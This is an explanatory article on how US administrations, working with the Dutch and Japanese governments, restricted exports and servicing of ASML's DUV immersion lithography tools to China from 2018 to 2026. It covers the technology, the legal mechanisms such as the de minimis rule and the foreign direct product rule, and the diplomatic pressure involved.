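# US Administrations and the Export and Servicing of DUV Immersion Lithography Tools to China, 2018–2026

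## What the machines do and how US law can reach them

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography prints chip patterns with 193-nanometre light that passes through a thin layer of water before reaching the silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the machines. They are the most advanced type of lithography tool that Chinese chipmakers can still buy, though only some models are available to them. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy machines that use the successor method, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which Donald Trump's first administration worked to keep out of China. Joe Biden's administration extended the effort to immersion machines. Trump's second administration has inherited the dispute over which immersion machines China may still buy and what servicing ASML may provide for those already there.

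*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that installed fleet at about 350 immersion machines worth more than $25 billion. With a fleet of roughly that size, maintenance matters almost as much as new sales.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A lithography machine, or scanner, is essentially a projector. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes how light shines through a mask carrying the pattern of one chip layer, and how the optics shrink the image and focus it onto a light-sensitive silicon wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. A chip is a stack of such layers, so each wafer returns to a scanner many times.

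How fine a pattern one exposure can print depends on a short formula, which ASML's *The Rayleigh criterion* sets out:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines, or roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 represents everything else in the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25.

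Immersion tools put water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture, which equals the refractive index of the material in that gap multiplied by the sine of the steepest angle at which light reaches the wafer. A sine cannot exceed 1 and the index of air is about 1, so a lens working through air cannot have a numerical aperture above about 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at the wavelength these tools use. ASML developed immersion in 2003, and the water lets its optics reach a numerical aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

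With a k1 of 0.28, a realistic value for a good factory, immersion gives 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nanometres. A perfect process, with a k1 of 0.25, would give about 36. For EUV, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, a k1 of 0.28 gives about 11.5. EUV can print finer features because its wavelength is fourteen times shorter, which more than offsets an aperture four times smaller. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machines use mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses, and a laser produces the light by vaporising droplets 50,000 times a second, as ASML's *Light and lasers* explains.

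"7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips. Their tightest lines actually have a half-pitch of very roughly 15 to 20 nanometres, about half the smallest that one immersion exposure can print. Chipmakers therefore use multiple patterning. They divide a dense pattern between two or more masks, print every second line, and then print the lines in between. In a related technique, they grow thin films along the sides of printed lines, use the films as new, closer lines, and cut them to length with further exposures.

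Immersion tools handle 28-nanometre chips comfortably and can make 7-nanometre-class ones with repeated exposures, but costs rise and yields fall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*, which cites Intel's troubled 10-nanometre launch as a warning. SMIC, China's largest foundry, probably made its chips for Huawei this way. If each extra pass ruined 1% of the chips, thirty extra passes would leave about 74% of them. Extra exposures also take scanner time. ASML's best immersion machines can run more than 6,000 wafers a day, but a layer that needs four exposures cuts that to about 1,500. A factory without EUV therefore needs more immersion scanners for the same output, so the number of machines China holds matters as well as their quality.

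### Overlay, and where ASML's models sit

Resolution was little use to a regulator who wanted to allow some immersion machines and block others, because they all use the same light and the advanced ones share the same 1.35 aperture. The machines differ in overlay, which ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* defines as how accurately one chip layer can be printed on top of the previous one.

Multiple patterning makes overlay, the accuracy with which one exposure lines up with another, critical. A single mask fixes the gaps between its lines, but when two masks share the lines, the gaps depend on where the second exposure lands. If the gaps should be 20 nanometres and the second exposure lands 4 nanometres off, one gap shrinks to 16 and its neighbour grows to 24. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* makes the same point about quadruple patterning, where errors have more chances to add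 up. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reported that in 2018 ASML was working to an overlay of 2.4 nanometres on finished 5-nanometre-class wafers, which limited the scanner itself to 1.9. The NXT:2000i met that limit, and the older NXT:1980D was accurate enough for 7-nanometre chips, which have looser requirements.

Published overlay figures are not always directly comparable, because companies measure three different things. Dedicated chuck overlay, the measure used in the US rules, compares layers printed on the same wafer table of the same machine. Machine-matched overlay compares layers printed on different machines, and its errors are larger. On-product overlay also includes errors introduced elsewhere in the factory.

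Raaijmakers, in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*, traces the error from 3 nanometres on the NXT:1950i of 2010 to 1.4 on the NXT:2000i and 1 on the NXT:2050i. The NXT:2100i and NXT:2150i came later, the second with on-product overlay 15% better than the first. The NXT:1965i, 1970i and 1980i families sit below the 2000i, though the ranking is less clear there. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a machine-matched overlay of 2.5 nanometres and describes a tool for "mid-critical" layers. Yet a company release carried by EEJournal credited the 1980Di with a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.2, lower than the 2000i's 1.4, although this was a demonstrated result and not a guaranteed specification. Regulators rank the 1980Di below the 2000i, but ASML markets it for multiple patterning at advanced nodes, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* recommends the 1965Ci for the same technique below 20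 nanometres. The overlay limits that Washington chose in 2023, 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, therefore divide a continuous product range, and neither marks a point at which a chip generation becomes impossible to make.

### What servicing involves

The fullest legal definition of servicing is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the MATCH Act, a bill that would write chip-tool controls into law. The definition covers on-site and remote installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training and process adjustment.

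A scanner needs this attention because its condition changes as it runs. Each lens element must sit within a nanometre of its correct position, and the light pulses warm the optics enough to distort the image. Thousands of small actuators correct for the heat during operation. Other things wear out, such as the laser gas. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists longer-lasting gas among the improvements that reduce downtime.

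Immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part, according to ChinaTalk's *Lithography*. A service cutoff would therefore more likely degrade them slowly, with accuracy slipping first and machines going out of use as parts failed. Factories could slow this decline by stripping some scanners to keep others running, since models share most of their parts. The shared parts also complicate any partial ban, because a part meant for a permitted machine may fit a forbidden one. ChinaTalk thinks ASML could police this because the company accounts for every tool.

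Servicing can also make a machine better than it was on delivery. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, the company's upgrade packages can bring any NXT machine up to the latest technology. A rule based only on a scanner's overlay on the day of sale would not account for these upgrades. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, current rules allow ASML to do basic maintenance in China but not upgrades that materially improve performance.

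### The American levers

The United States does not make these machines, so its officials need a legal basis for restricting them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its powers over goods extend only to items "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, such an item needs a licence only if another provision requires one for that product, destination, buyer or use.

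Direct licensing is the most straightforward form of US control. It covers anything located in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. This includes a laser part from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California, even when the part ships from a warehouse in Europe, but not a complete scanner from the Netherlands. Washington could still restrict the scanner by licensing its American components only on condition that the finished machine stays out of China. The MATCH Act lists this as one of its two routes, and the other is to claim jurisdiction over the machine itself.

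The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers. Under the standard in its listing notices, BIS can add a foreign organisation when there is reasonable cause to believe, on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Suppliers then need a licence to send the organisation items already subject to US law, but the listing does not by itself bring a Dutch machine under that law. Nor does a listing automatically cover a company's affiliates. In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

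US law can also reach the machine itself through its American content. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product bound for China normally becomes subject to the EAR once controlled US content exceeds 25% of its value. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, content generally counts only if it would need a licence or a licence exception for China. For example, a $60 million scanner might contain $12 million of American parts, of which $6 million worth would need a licence if shipped to China on their own. Its controlled share would be 10%, so this rule would not make the scanner subject to the EAR.

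BIS can also lower the threshold to zero. It has done so for a class of immersion scanners bound for factories making advanced logic chips, so any controlled American content brings such a scanner under US export rules. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the equipment on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. From then on, ASML had to apply to the Dutch government rather than the American one for licences to ship the NXT:1970i and 1980i, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

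The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) applies to a product because of how it was made, regardless of how much of its content is American. In the basic form, a foreign-made item falls under US law if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The versions that BIS wrote for chip tools in December 2024 also cover a machine that contains such an item. A modern scanner contains many chips, and almost any chip has been made, or at least tested, with equipment built on US technology, so a single chip can be enough to bring the scanner under the rule.

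The FDPR's product scope is nearly unlimited, but each version also requires a particular destination, buyer or use, and the buyer-based versions apply only if the exporter knows of the buyer's involvement. BIS can also exempt whole countries, and it exempted both Japan and the Netherlands from the chip-tool versions. Those versions apply to commodities, such as a replacement lens, but not to a Dutch engineer's labor.

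The US-person rule requires American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before they ship or service equipment, even wholly foreign equipment, for Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips. For the most sensitive tools, the licence requirement for shipping applies whatever the factory makes, but servicing needs a licence only at advanced factories. However, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed partner countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer employed by ASML can therefore service a scanner in an advanced Chinese factory without breaching this rule, while an American working for a Chinese toolmaker cannot. The exemption does not cover companies incorporated in the United States.

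The other levers leave much that only the Dutch government can cleanly stop, especially work by Dutch staff using Dutch parts. Diplomacy needs no legal trigger and in principle has no technical limit, because The Hague can refuse a licence for its own reasons. It produced the most complete restriction so far, the ban on sending ASML's EUV machines to Chinese customers. Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* reports that the Netherlands has never allowed these shipments because of US pressure. But diplomacy works only as far as the ally consents. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners. Diplomacy is also tied to the legal levers, since American diplomats can threaten to use the FDPR or offer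 an exemption from it.

### Whole country or single factory

A countrywide control restricts sales to every buyer in a country, while a facility-based control applies only to named companies or to factories making chips above a set level. Both were in force for immersion machines by January 2024. That month, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors he expected China to get no licences for the NXT:2000i and later models, and only "a handful of fabs" to be refused the 1970i and 1980i, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024).

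The facility-based approach spares the large trade in machines that make ordinary chips, such as those for cars or household appliances, so allies lose fewer sales. But it depends on knowing what each factory does with its machines. A scanner bought for 28-nanometre work is equally capable of multiple patterning, and it may end up in a different building from the one named in the application. Countrywide controls remove most of that guesswork, but also most of the sales. They can still include deliberate exemptions. The MATCH Act's version exempts existing foreign-owned and foreign-operated factories in China, as long as they remain so.

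Both kinds of control require the exporter to apply for a licence, so neither is automatically a ban, and the chance of approval depends on the review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without a fixed starting point. Under a "presumption of denial", they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under the US-person rule, they consider the level of the technology, the customer, the exporter's compliance plan and contracts already signed, so approval is unlikely but possible. The MATCH Act would instead impose a "policy of denial", which leaves officials almost no room to approve an application.

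## From the EUV block to the first DUV limits, 2018–2023

### One EUV machine

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine worth about $150 million to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. Trump's first administration spent the following year trying to stop the delivery. Most public knowledge of that effort comes from a January 2020 Reuters article, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, which relies mainly on unnamed sources.

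US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine, but according to one source its American content was below the 25% that would have brought it under US law. By late 2019 the department was considering a lower threshold. The Dutch government could already block the sale by refusing ASML an export licence. ASML needed one because lithography equipment falls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

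Several parts of the US government worked to persuade the Dutch. Defense Department officials raised security concerns with the Dutch defence ministry at several meetings, and the two governments held talks at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. In public, Pompeo asked only that allies do nothing to "endanger our shared security interest" and did not mention chip equipment. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, deputy national security adviser Charles Kupperman raised the matter with the Dutch delegation. Rutte also received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired ASML's technology.

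ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, almost three weeks before that visit, so the Dutch government only had to decide whether to issue another, and it did not issue one. A public Dutch database shows no new licence in the eight weeks when a renewal would normally have come up. The Dutch foreign ministry said only that it had sovereign discretion over licences, so the link to US pressure rests on the timing and on what Reuters' sources said. American law did not cover the machine, which is why Washington had to ask the Dutch government. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) wrongly attributes the block to US rules imposed in 2019.

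None of this affected immersion machines. ASML expected its sales in China to grow in 2020 with or without the EUV licence, because it was still shipping older equipment there.

### SMIC and the 10-nanometre line

The first Trump administration came closest to a rule on DUV in its last weeks. On 18 December 2020 BIS put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List. It cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which blurs the boundary between commercial companies and the armed forces. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) required a licence for everything subject to US law. BIS would presume denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, including EUV technology, and would judge everything else case by case.

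A Commerce official called this a "forward-looking technology redline" in a press call covered by Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The official said SMIC was still mainly making older chips and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to produce chips at 10 nanometres and below.

*Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, a note on the listing by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, points out that the rule did not specify which items BIS had in mind. Immersion scanners make older chips as well as 7-nanometre-class ones, so it is hard to call them "uniquely required" for the smaller ones. SMIC could also still buy Dutch-built scanners that were outside US law. The listing affected American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research more, because they could no longer sell SMIC certain advanced products. It also failed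 to stop SMIC from making 7-nanometre-class chips. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported one in a bitcoin-mining machine.

### The Biden administration turns to immersion

By then the Biden administration had asked the Dutch for further restrictions. When the request became public, van Gerven (2022) recalled that a US national security commission had already recommended controls in 2021 on equipment able to make chips at 16 nanometres and below, naming both immersion lithography and EUV.

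The administration wanted the Dutch government to bar sales of some DUV machines to China, mainly immersion tools. Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves raised the request on a trip to the Netherlands and Belgium in late May and early June 2022, according to Bloomberg's *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022). He also visited ASML's headquarters and met its chief executive, Peter Wennink.

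By a Chinese brokerage's count, ASML sold 81 immersion machines in 2021 and its Japanese rival Nikon sold four, so the Dutch and Japanese governments controlled practically the whole supply. But the Dutch had more to lose than in 2019, when they withheld a single machine. Factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, provided 14.7% of ASML's revenue in 2021, and DUV tools also made many of the ordinary chips that were then in short supply. Wennink argued that DUV was already mature technology, and Rutte said in June that he was against reconsidering trade relations with China. By early July the Dutch government had not agreed to any limits on DUV sales.

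Biden's national security adviser explained the reasoning behind the wider controls that September. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", needing to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan did not mention lithography, but the change bears directly on immersion machines. Because they are one generation behind EUV, the United States could leave them unrestricted under the old approach but not under the new one.

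Sullivan also said the controls on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded from this that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, as well as stop technology from spreading.

### Why the October 2022 rule missed ASML's scanners

Three weeks after the speech, on 7 October, BIS released BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It restricted supplies to any factory in China that made chips past one of three thresholds:

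- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors (the raised, three-dimensional kind that chipmakers adopted at about that size)
- DRAM, or working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash storage with 128 layers or more

This was much broader than the SMIC listing. The threshold for logic chips rose from 10 nanometres and now applied to every factory in China instead of only SMIC's. The words "uniquely required" were also removed. Anything subject to US law needed a licence if the exporter knew it was for chip production at such a factory. BIS would presume denial of licences for Chinese-owned factories and consider those for American and allied-owned ones case by case.

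BIS justified the controls mainly on military grounds, arguing that advanced chips help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and speed up military planning and mass surveillance. Military-civil fusion also made it hard for a supplier to know which of a Chinese factory's products would reach the armed forces. BIS therefore tied the controls to how advanced the chips were, so nobody had to prove a military use. It considered the matter urgent enough to issue the rule before taking comments.

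The factory restriction did not apply to ASML's immersion scanners because it covered only items subject to US law. BIS created a new category of controlled equipment, but it contained only tools for depositing metal films. The package's new foreign direct product rules applied to advanced chips and supercomputers. A Dutch-built scanner was therefore not covered unless its US content exceeded the 25% threshold.

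The US-person rule applied abroad, and the exemption for Americans at allied companies came only a year later. ASML told its American employees to stop supporting customers in China, though its other staff could continue.

American toolmakers had now lost customers that ASML and Japanese companies could still supply. Many companies complained about this to BIS. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarised and answered their comments. Some companies warned that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. Others argued that BIS should have secured allied support before acting. BIS replied that it was still seeking joint controls but that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for them.

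### The Dutch and Japanese rules

The Netherlands and Japan came round to the US position in January 2023, when officials from the three countries concluded talks in Washington. None of the governments published a text, so outsiders can infer what they agreed only from the rules that followed.

Japan added immersion scanners and other advanced equipment to its control list, for all destinations, on 23 July. The Dutch government announced its plans in March, published the regulation in June and brought it into force on 1 September. The regulation requires a licence for exports outside the European Union of immersion machines with a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, and it does not single out China. It covers ASML's NXT:2000i and later models.

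ThePrint (2024) reported that the Dutch permit requirement followed pressure from the US government. Dick Schoof, who succeeded Rutte as prime minister, told an interviewer that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", but added that the two countries were aligned on China (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025).

The Dutch limit did not cover the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which have lower rated accuracy but can still make 7-nanometre-class chips. ASML could sell them to any Chinese factory without a Dutch or US licence. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre-class processor made by SMIC, and the next US rule, released on 17 October, targeted those two models.

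### The October 2023 rule, step by step

The rule took effect on 17 November. For a foreign-built DUV scanner, it works as a series of tests.

The first is resolution. A machine that uses light of 193 nanometres or longer qualifies if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a k1 of 0.25. Turned around, the formula gives the smallest numerical aperture that qualifies:

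0.25 × 193 / 45 ≈ 1.07

Only immersion machines have an aperture that large.

The rule also sets two bands for maximum dedicated chuck overlay, one for machines at 1.50 nanometres or less and one for those above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres. Less accurate machines, with overlay above 2.4 nanometres, are not on the list.

Being on the list does not by itself bring a Dutch machine under US law, so BIS also changed the de minimis rule. It cut the threshold from 25% to zero for machines in the band from 1.50 to 2.4 nanometres, but kept it at 25% for more accurate machines, presumably because the Dutch and Japanese rules already covered them.

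The zero threshold applies only to machines destined for the development or production of advanced logic chips. This excludes memory factories, although other parts of the same rule treat some memory chips as advanced. The threshold also does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has the equipment on its own control list. BIS explained that it did not need to add a control where an equivalent one existed, and named Japan in a footnote. The exception gave the Dutch government a reason to extend its own list, which it did in September 2024.

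Suppose that in December 2023 ASML wants to ship an NXT:1980Di from the Netherlands to a Chinese-owned factory that makes 14-nanometre logic chips.

1. Like other advanced immersion machines, it can print features of about 36 nanometres by this formula, so it passes the 45-nanometre test.
2. Its usual specification for dedicated chuck overlay is 1.6 nanometres, which puts it in the second band. ASML has demonstrated 1.2, but the rule refers to the maximum value, and ASML itself applied this provision to the 1980i family.
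3. It contains controlled American components, so with a zero threshold it is subject to US law.
4. The factory makes advanced logic chips.
5. The Dutch control list stops at 1.5 nanometres, so the exception does not apply.

ASML would therefore need a licence from BIS, which would presume denial unless an equivalent foreign product was available outside US law. Small changes to the sale give quite different results, assuming that controlled American content stays below 25%:

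| Sale in December 2023 | Licence needed from |
|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di to a Chinese 14-nanometre logic factory | United States |
| NXT:1980Di to a Chinese 28-nanometre logic factory | Neither government |
| NXT:1980Di to a Chinese memory factory | Neither government |
| NXT:2000i to any factory in China | Netherlands |
| Nikon immersion scanner to a Chinese 14-nanometre logic factory | Japan |

BIS called its method a "scalpel approach", meant to slow China's military modernisation without unduly interfering with trade. It cited China's goal of having, by 2027, a military able to deter the United States from intervening in a crisis over Taiwan, a goal that had little to do with chips for cars and appliances.

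Several companies told BIS that they did not have the information needed to apply such targeted controls. They asked for a public list of advanced factories, since two suppliers could investigate the same factory and reach different conclusions. BIS said it would add companies to the Entity List as it identified them, but that the list would never be complete and suppliers would still have to make their own checks.

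Another commenter thought the controls were too weak, warning that Chinese foundries might resell equipment to companies that made military products and that the US government would struggle to control a machine after delivery. BIS accepted that such transfers were a concern and pointed to three safeguards: its licence requirements, Chinese import certificates, and the suppliers' staff who typically work on site. The third depends on suppliers continuing to service their machines.

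### The last shipments of 2023

Under the Dutch rule, ASML obtained licences to keep shipping its best immersion machines to China after 1 September, but it told Chinese customers not to expect any more from 1 January 2024. Buyers had known since the spring that restrictions were coming. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, and ThePrint reported that Chinese customers would probably account for almost half of sales in the second half of the year.

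The deadline did not account for all of these sales. ASML said that it was filling older orders, largely for factories making mature chips, and the Dutch rule did not cover many of the machines it sold to China.

Shortly before the end of the year, the Dutch government partly revoked an export licence for ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines. ASML disclosed this in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, and said it affected "a small number of customers in China". The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). ASML had held licences to send three top-end DUV machines to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *ASML restricted from shipping some chip-making gear to China* (2024), but it was unclear how many the revocation stopped.

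DutchNews cites a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government acted under US pressure. Bloomberg's sources said Sullivan had called the Dutch government about the pending shipments, and that Dutch officials told the Americans to take the matter up with ASML. ASML's statement mentions recent discussions with the US government, but only about the scope of the October rule. The evidence for the American role therefore comes from anonymous sources, though it fits the pattern of the previous five years. The revocation came too late to affect most of the year's deliveries, and US officials were still complaining about those deliveries in 2026.

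## The servicing dispute and the December 2024 rule

### Who could repair what

By early 2024 the Dutch, Japanese and American governments all restricted sales of the best new machines, but they treated machines already in China differently. Since October 2022 the US-person rule had made it hard for American companies to service tools in advanced Chinese factories, even tools they had sold before the rule. Alper and Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Dutch and Japanese rules had no similar restriction. In a SMIC factory making 7-nanometre-class chips, Applied Materials would have needed a US licence to maintain its own machines, while ASML's Dutch staff could work on the factory's scanners.

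This kept the scanners running but also moved business from American companies to their rivals. Lofgren and Padilla (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, gave an example in a letter to BIS. In late 2022, Lam Research, then the only maker of certain etching machines for memory chips, had to abandon its machines at the Chinese memory maker YMTC. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker also working in the factory, then quickly developed similar technology and took Lam's place in the Chinese market.

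Maintenance made up about 20% of ASML's revenue, according to *Dutch set to comply with US demands on China exports* (Sterling, 2024). The company had sold €10 billion of equipment to chipmakers in China over three years, though much of it was not subject to export restrictions and some had gone to foreign-owned factories.

### What Estevez asked for

At a press conference on 27 March 2024, BIS head Alan Estevez said the United States wanted allied companies to stop some, but not all, of the work they were doing under contracts that predated the October 2023 rule. He said there was "no point in" restricting "routine servicing" that Chinese companies could do themselves, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China* (2024). The United States was "pushing for not servicing of those key components", meaning more complicated work and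 "more serious parts". He declined to name the parts and said the governments were still discussing which servicing to restrict.

It was also unclear whether the allies had the legal power to do this. Asked about the Netherlands, Estevez said only that officials were working through "what their legal authorities are". Lim (2024) reported in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* that Washington was also pressing Japan and South Korea for tighter controls on chip tools.

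In his speech at the same conference, *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024*, Estevez (2024) explained why he wanted the allies to act. He said unilateral controls were less effective and created "an unlevel playing field for U.S. companies", which could undermine American technological leadership. He added that the United States often had to lead, but that the administration gave the highest priority to making sure it was not alone.

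He was due to raise the servicing contracts with Dutch officials and ASML executives on 8 April. The Dutch foreign ministry said a few days earlier that it would judge Chinese requests "case by case", weighing the risk of military use. This was less strict than the US presumption of denial, but Sterling expected the Dutch to be slow to approve maintenance requests and quick to refuse them. One reason was that the Netherlands was sending F-16s to Ukraine and wanted continued American support for European security. Rutte had also just told reporters in Beijing that China's support for Russia was a serious problem. But his government was trying to stop ASML, the country's biggest company, from moving operations abroad.

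Rutte's government never agreed to a general ban. Bloomberg reported that the government resisted adding restrictions on servicing and asked for more time to see what effect the existing export bans were having.

### The threat of July 2024

Estevez visited the Netherlands and Japan to press for wider controls, but by summer neither country had agreed to them. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the administration had told both governments it might use the FDPR if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. According to Silicon UK's *US Considers Further Chip Restrictions For China*, officials presented this as increasingly likely unless the allies tightened their own rules. Van Gerven (2024) noted in *More China restrictions loom as ASML posts upbeat Q2 results* that the threat specifically concerned the servicing of equipment already in Chinese factories. ASML's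 shares fell 11% on the same day the company reported that China had provided nearly half of its second-quarter revenue.

An FDPR appealed to Washington because BIS could write it without waiting for The Hague or Tokyo to change their regulations. US officials thought both governments were moving too slowly. A senior Biden official confirmed to Bloomberg that the government had raised the possibility of using the rule against allies that did not align their controls. The aim was to get those allies to impose their own controls, according to *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024).

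American companies wanted equal treatment, but not all of them wanted it through tougher rules. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA argued for months against further unilateral restrictions on important Chinese customers, because Tokyo Electron and ASML could keep supplying them. Lofgren and Padilla took up the argument in an August letter. They pointed out that no other country had anything like the Entity List, that allied licensing was much more lenient, and that only the United States restricted equipment for memory chips. They asked BIS to use "all forms of leverage" on allies and offered to support tariffs on competing allied technology. They also asked BIS to pause new unilateral controls until it could show that the controls would not harm American competitiveness. They did not name the FDPR, but their request was broad enough to include it.

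Opponents thought the threat would do more harm than good. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, warned in *No Carrots, Just Sticks* that the Netherlands could push the European Union to retaliate with tariffs or restrictions on American intellectual property, under a law the EU had never used. Unnamed Japanese officials were already saying they would not comply. Eitel also argued that acting without allied consent gave China time to stockpile machines and buy through middlemen. A critical essay in Defense Opinion said the Dutch and Japanese had each made one small concession to Washington in 2023 and had since refused to make any more.

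Eitel also warned, as companies had already told BIS, that US controls encourage foreign companies to avoid American technology. This is a better argument against the de minimis rule than against the FDPR, because a scanner with no American parts could still fall under the FDPR because of its chips. To avoid American technology, ASML would also have to replace the light sources made by its subsidiary Cymer. The warning is more convincing over a decade or more, especially about makers of simpler equipment.

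An unnamed US official shared the concern about cooperation, telling Reuters that "effective export controls rely on multilateral buy-in" in a story RTÉ ran as *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*. By then, two weeks after the threat became public, officials had drafted a rule that exempted the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and more than 30 other countries. The draft still covered exports from Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. ASML's shares rose 6.5% on the news.

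### The Hague takes over two models

Schoof, a former spy chief, had taken office that July. In August Bloomberg reported that his government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences to service tools and supply spare parts in China when they expired at the end of the year. The decision was expected to cover the company's best DUV machines. Schoof did not confirm this and said ASML's interests would weigh heavily in any decision, according to TrendForce's *Dutch PM Claims to Prioritize ASML’s Interests Amid Potential Export Restrictions* (2024).

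On 6 September the Dutch government announced a different measure, extending its own licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and 1980i, the two models Washington had brought under US law in October 2023. In Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), trade minister Reinette Klever said technological advances had made exporting this equipment riskier. The government would decide case by case, "so this is not an export ban".

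The Dutch had their own reasons for the extension. Members of parliament had asked what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML had struggled with two licensing systems, according to Sterling's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The US rule did not apply where the exporting country had an equivalent control, so the extension returned licensing decisions to the Dutch government. It is therefore hard to tell how much the July threat contributed.

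From 7 September 2024, ASML needed a Dutch licence to sell an NXT:1980Di to any customer outside the European Union, including the Chinese memory factories and 28-nanometre logic factories that the US rule had not covered. But sales to advanced logic factories moved from a US presumption of denial to Dutch case-by-case review. ASML called the change "technical" and expected no effect on its financial outlook, which suggests it expected few additional refusals.

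The extension also affected servicing. The foreign ministry said on 10 September that ASML needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for any machine in China now under the controls, including the two added models, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024). This gave the Dutch government power over much of what Estevez had called key components. The ministry also indicated that it planned no further servicing restrictions. This was consistent with the August report, because the government could refuse to renew a licence without writing a new rule.

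ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected US pressure to continue regardless of who won the November election. He said US demands were increasingly about economics rather than security. He also said Chinese chipmakers would be able to make 7-nanometre, 5-nanometre and eventually 3-nanometre chips with DUV tools, but with worsening yields that would make production uneconomic.

### Inside the December rule

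The administration finished its package after Trump won the election. By late November, Hawkins reported, the Dutch and Japanese showed little interest in aligning with a government that was about to leave office. American toolmakers had also warned of "catastrophic harm" from tougher measures. The administration dropped some of the Huawei suppliers it had considered listing, including the memory maker ChangXin, and aimed most of the new listings at Chinese companies that build chip tools rather than use them. These choices fit with the planned exemption for allies, because each additional Chinese factory BIS listed was a customer that American companies could lose to ASML and Tokyo Electron.

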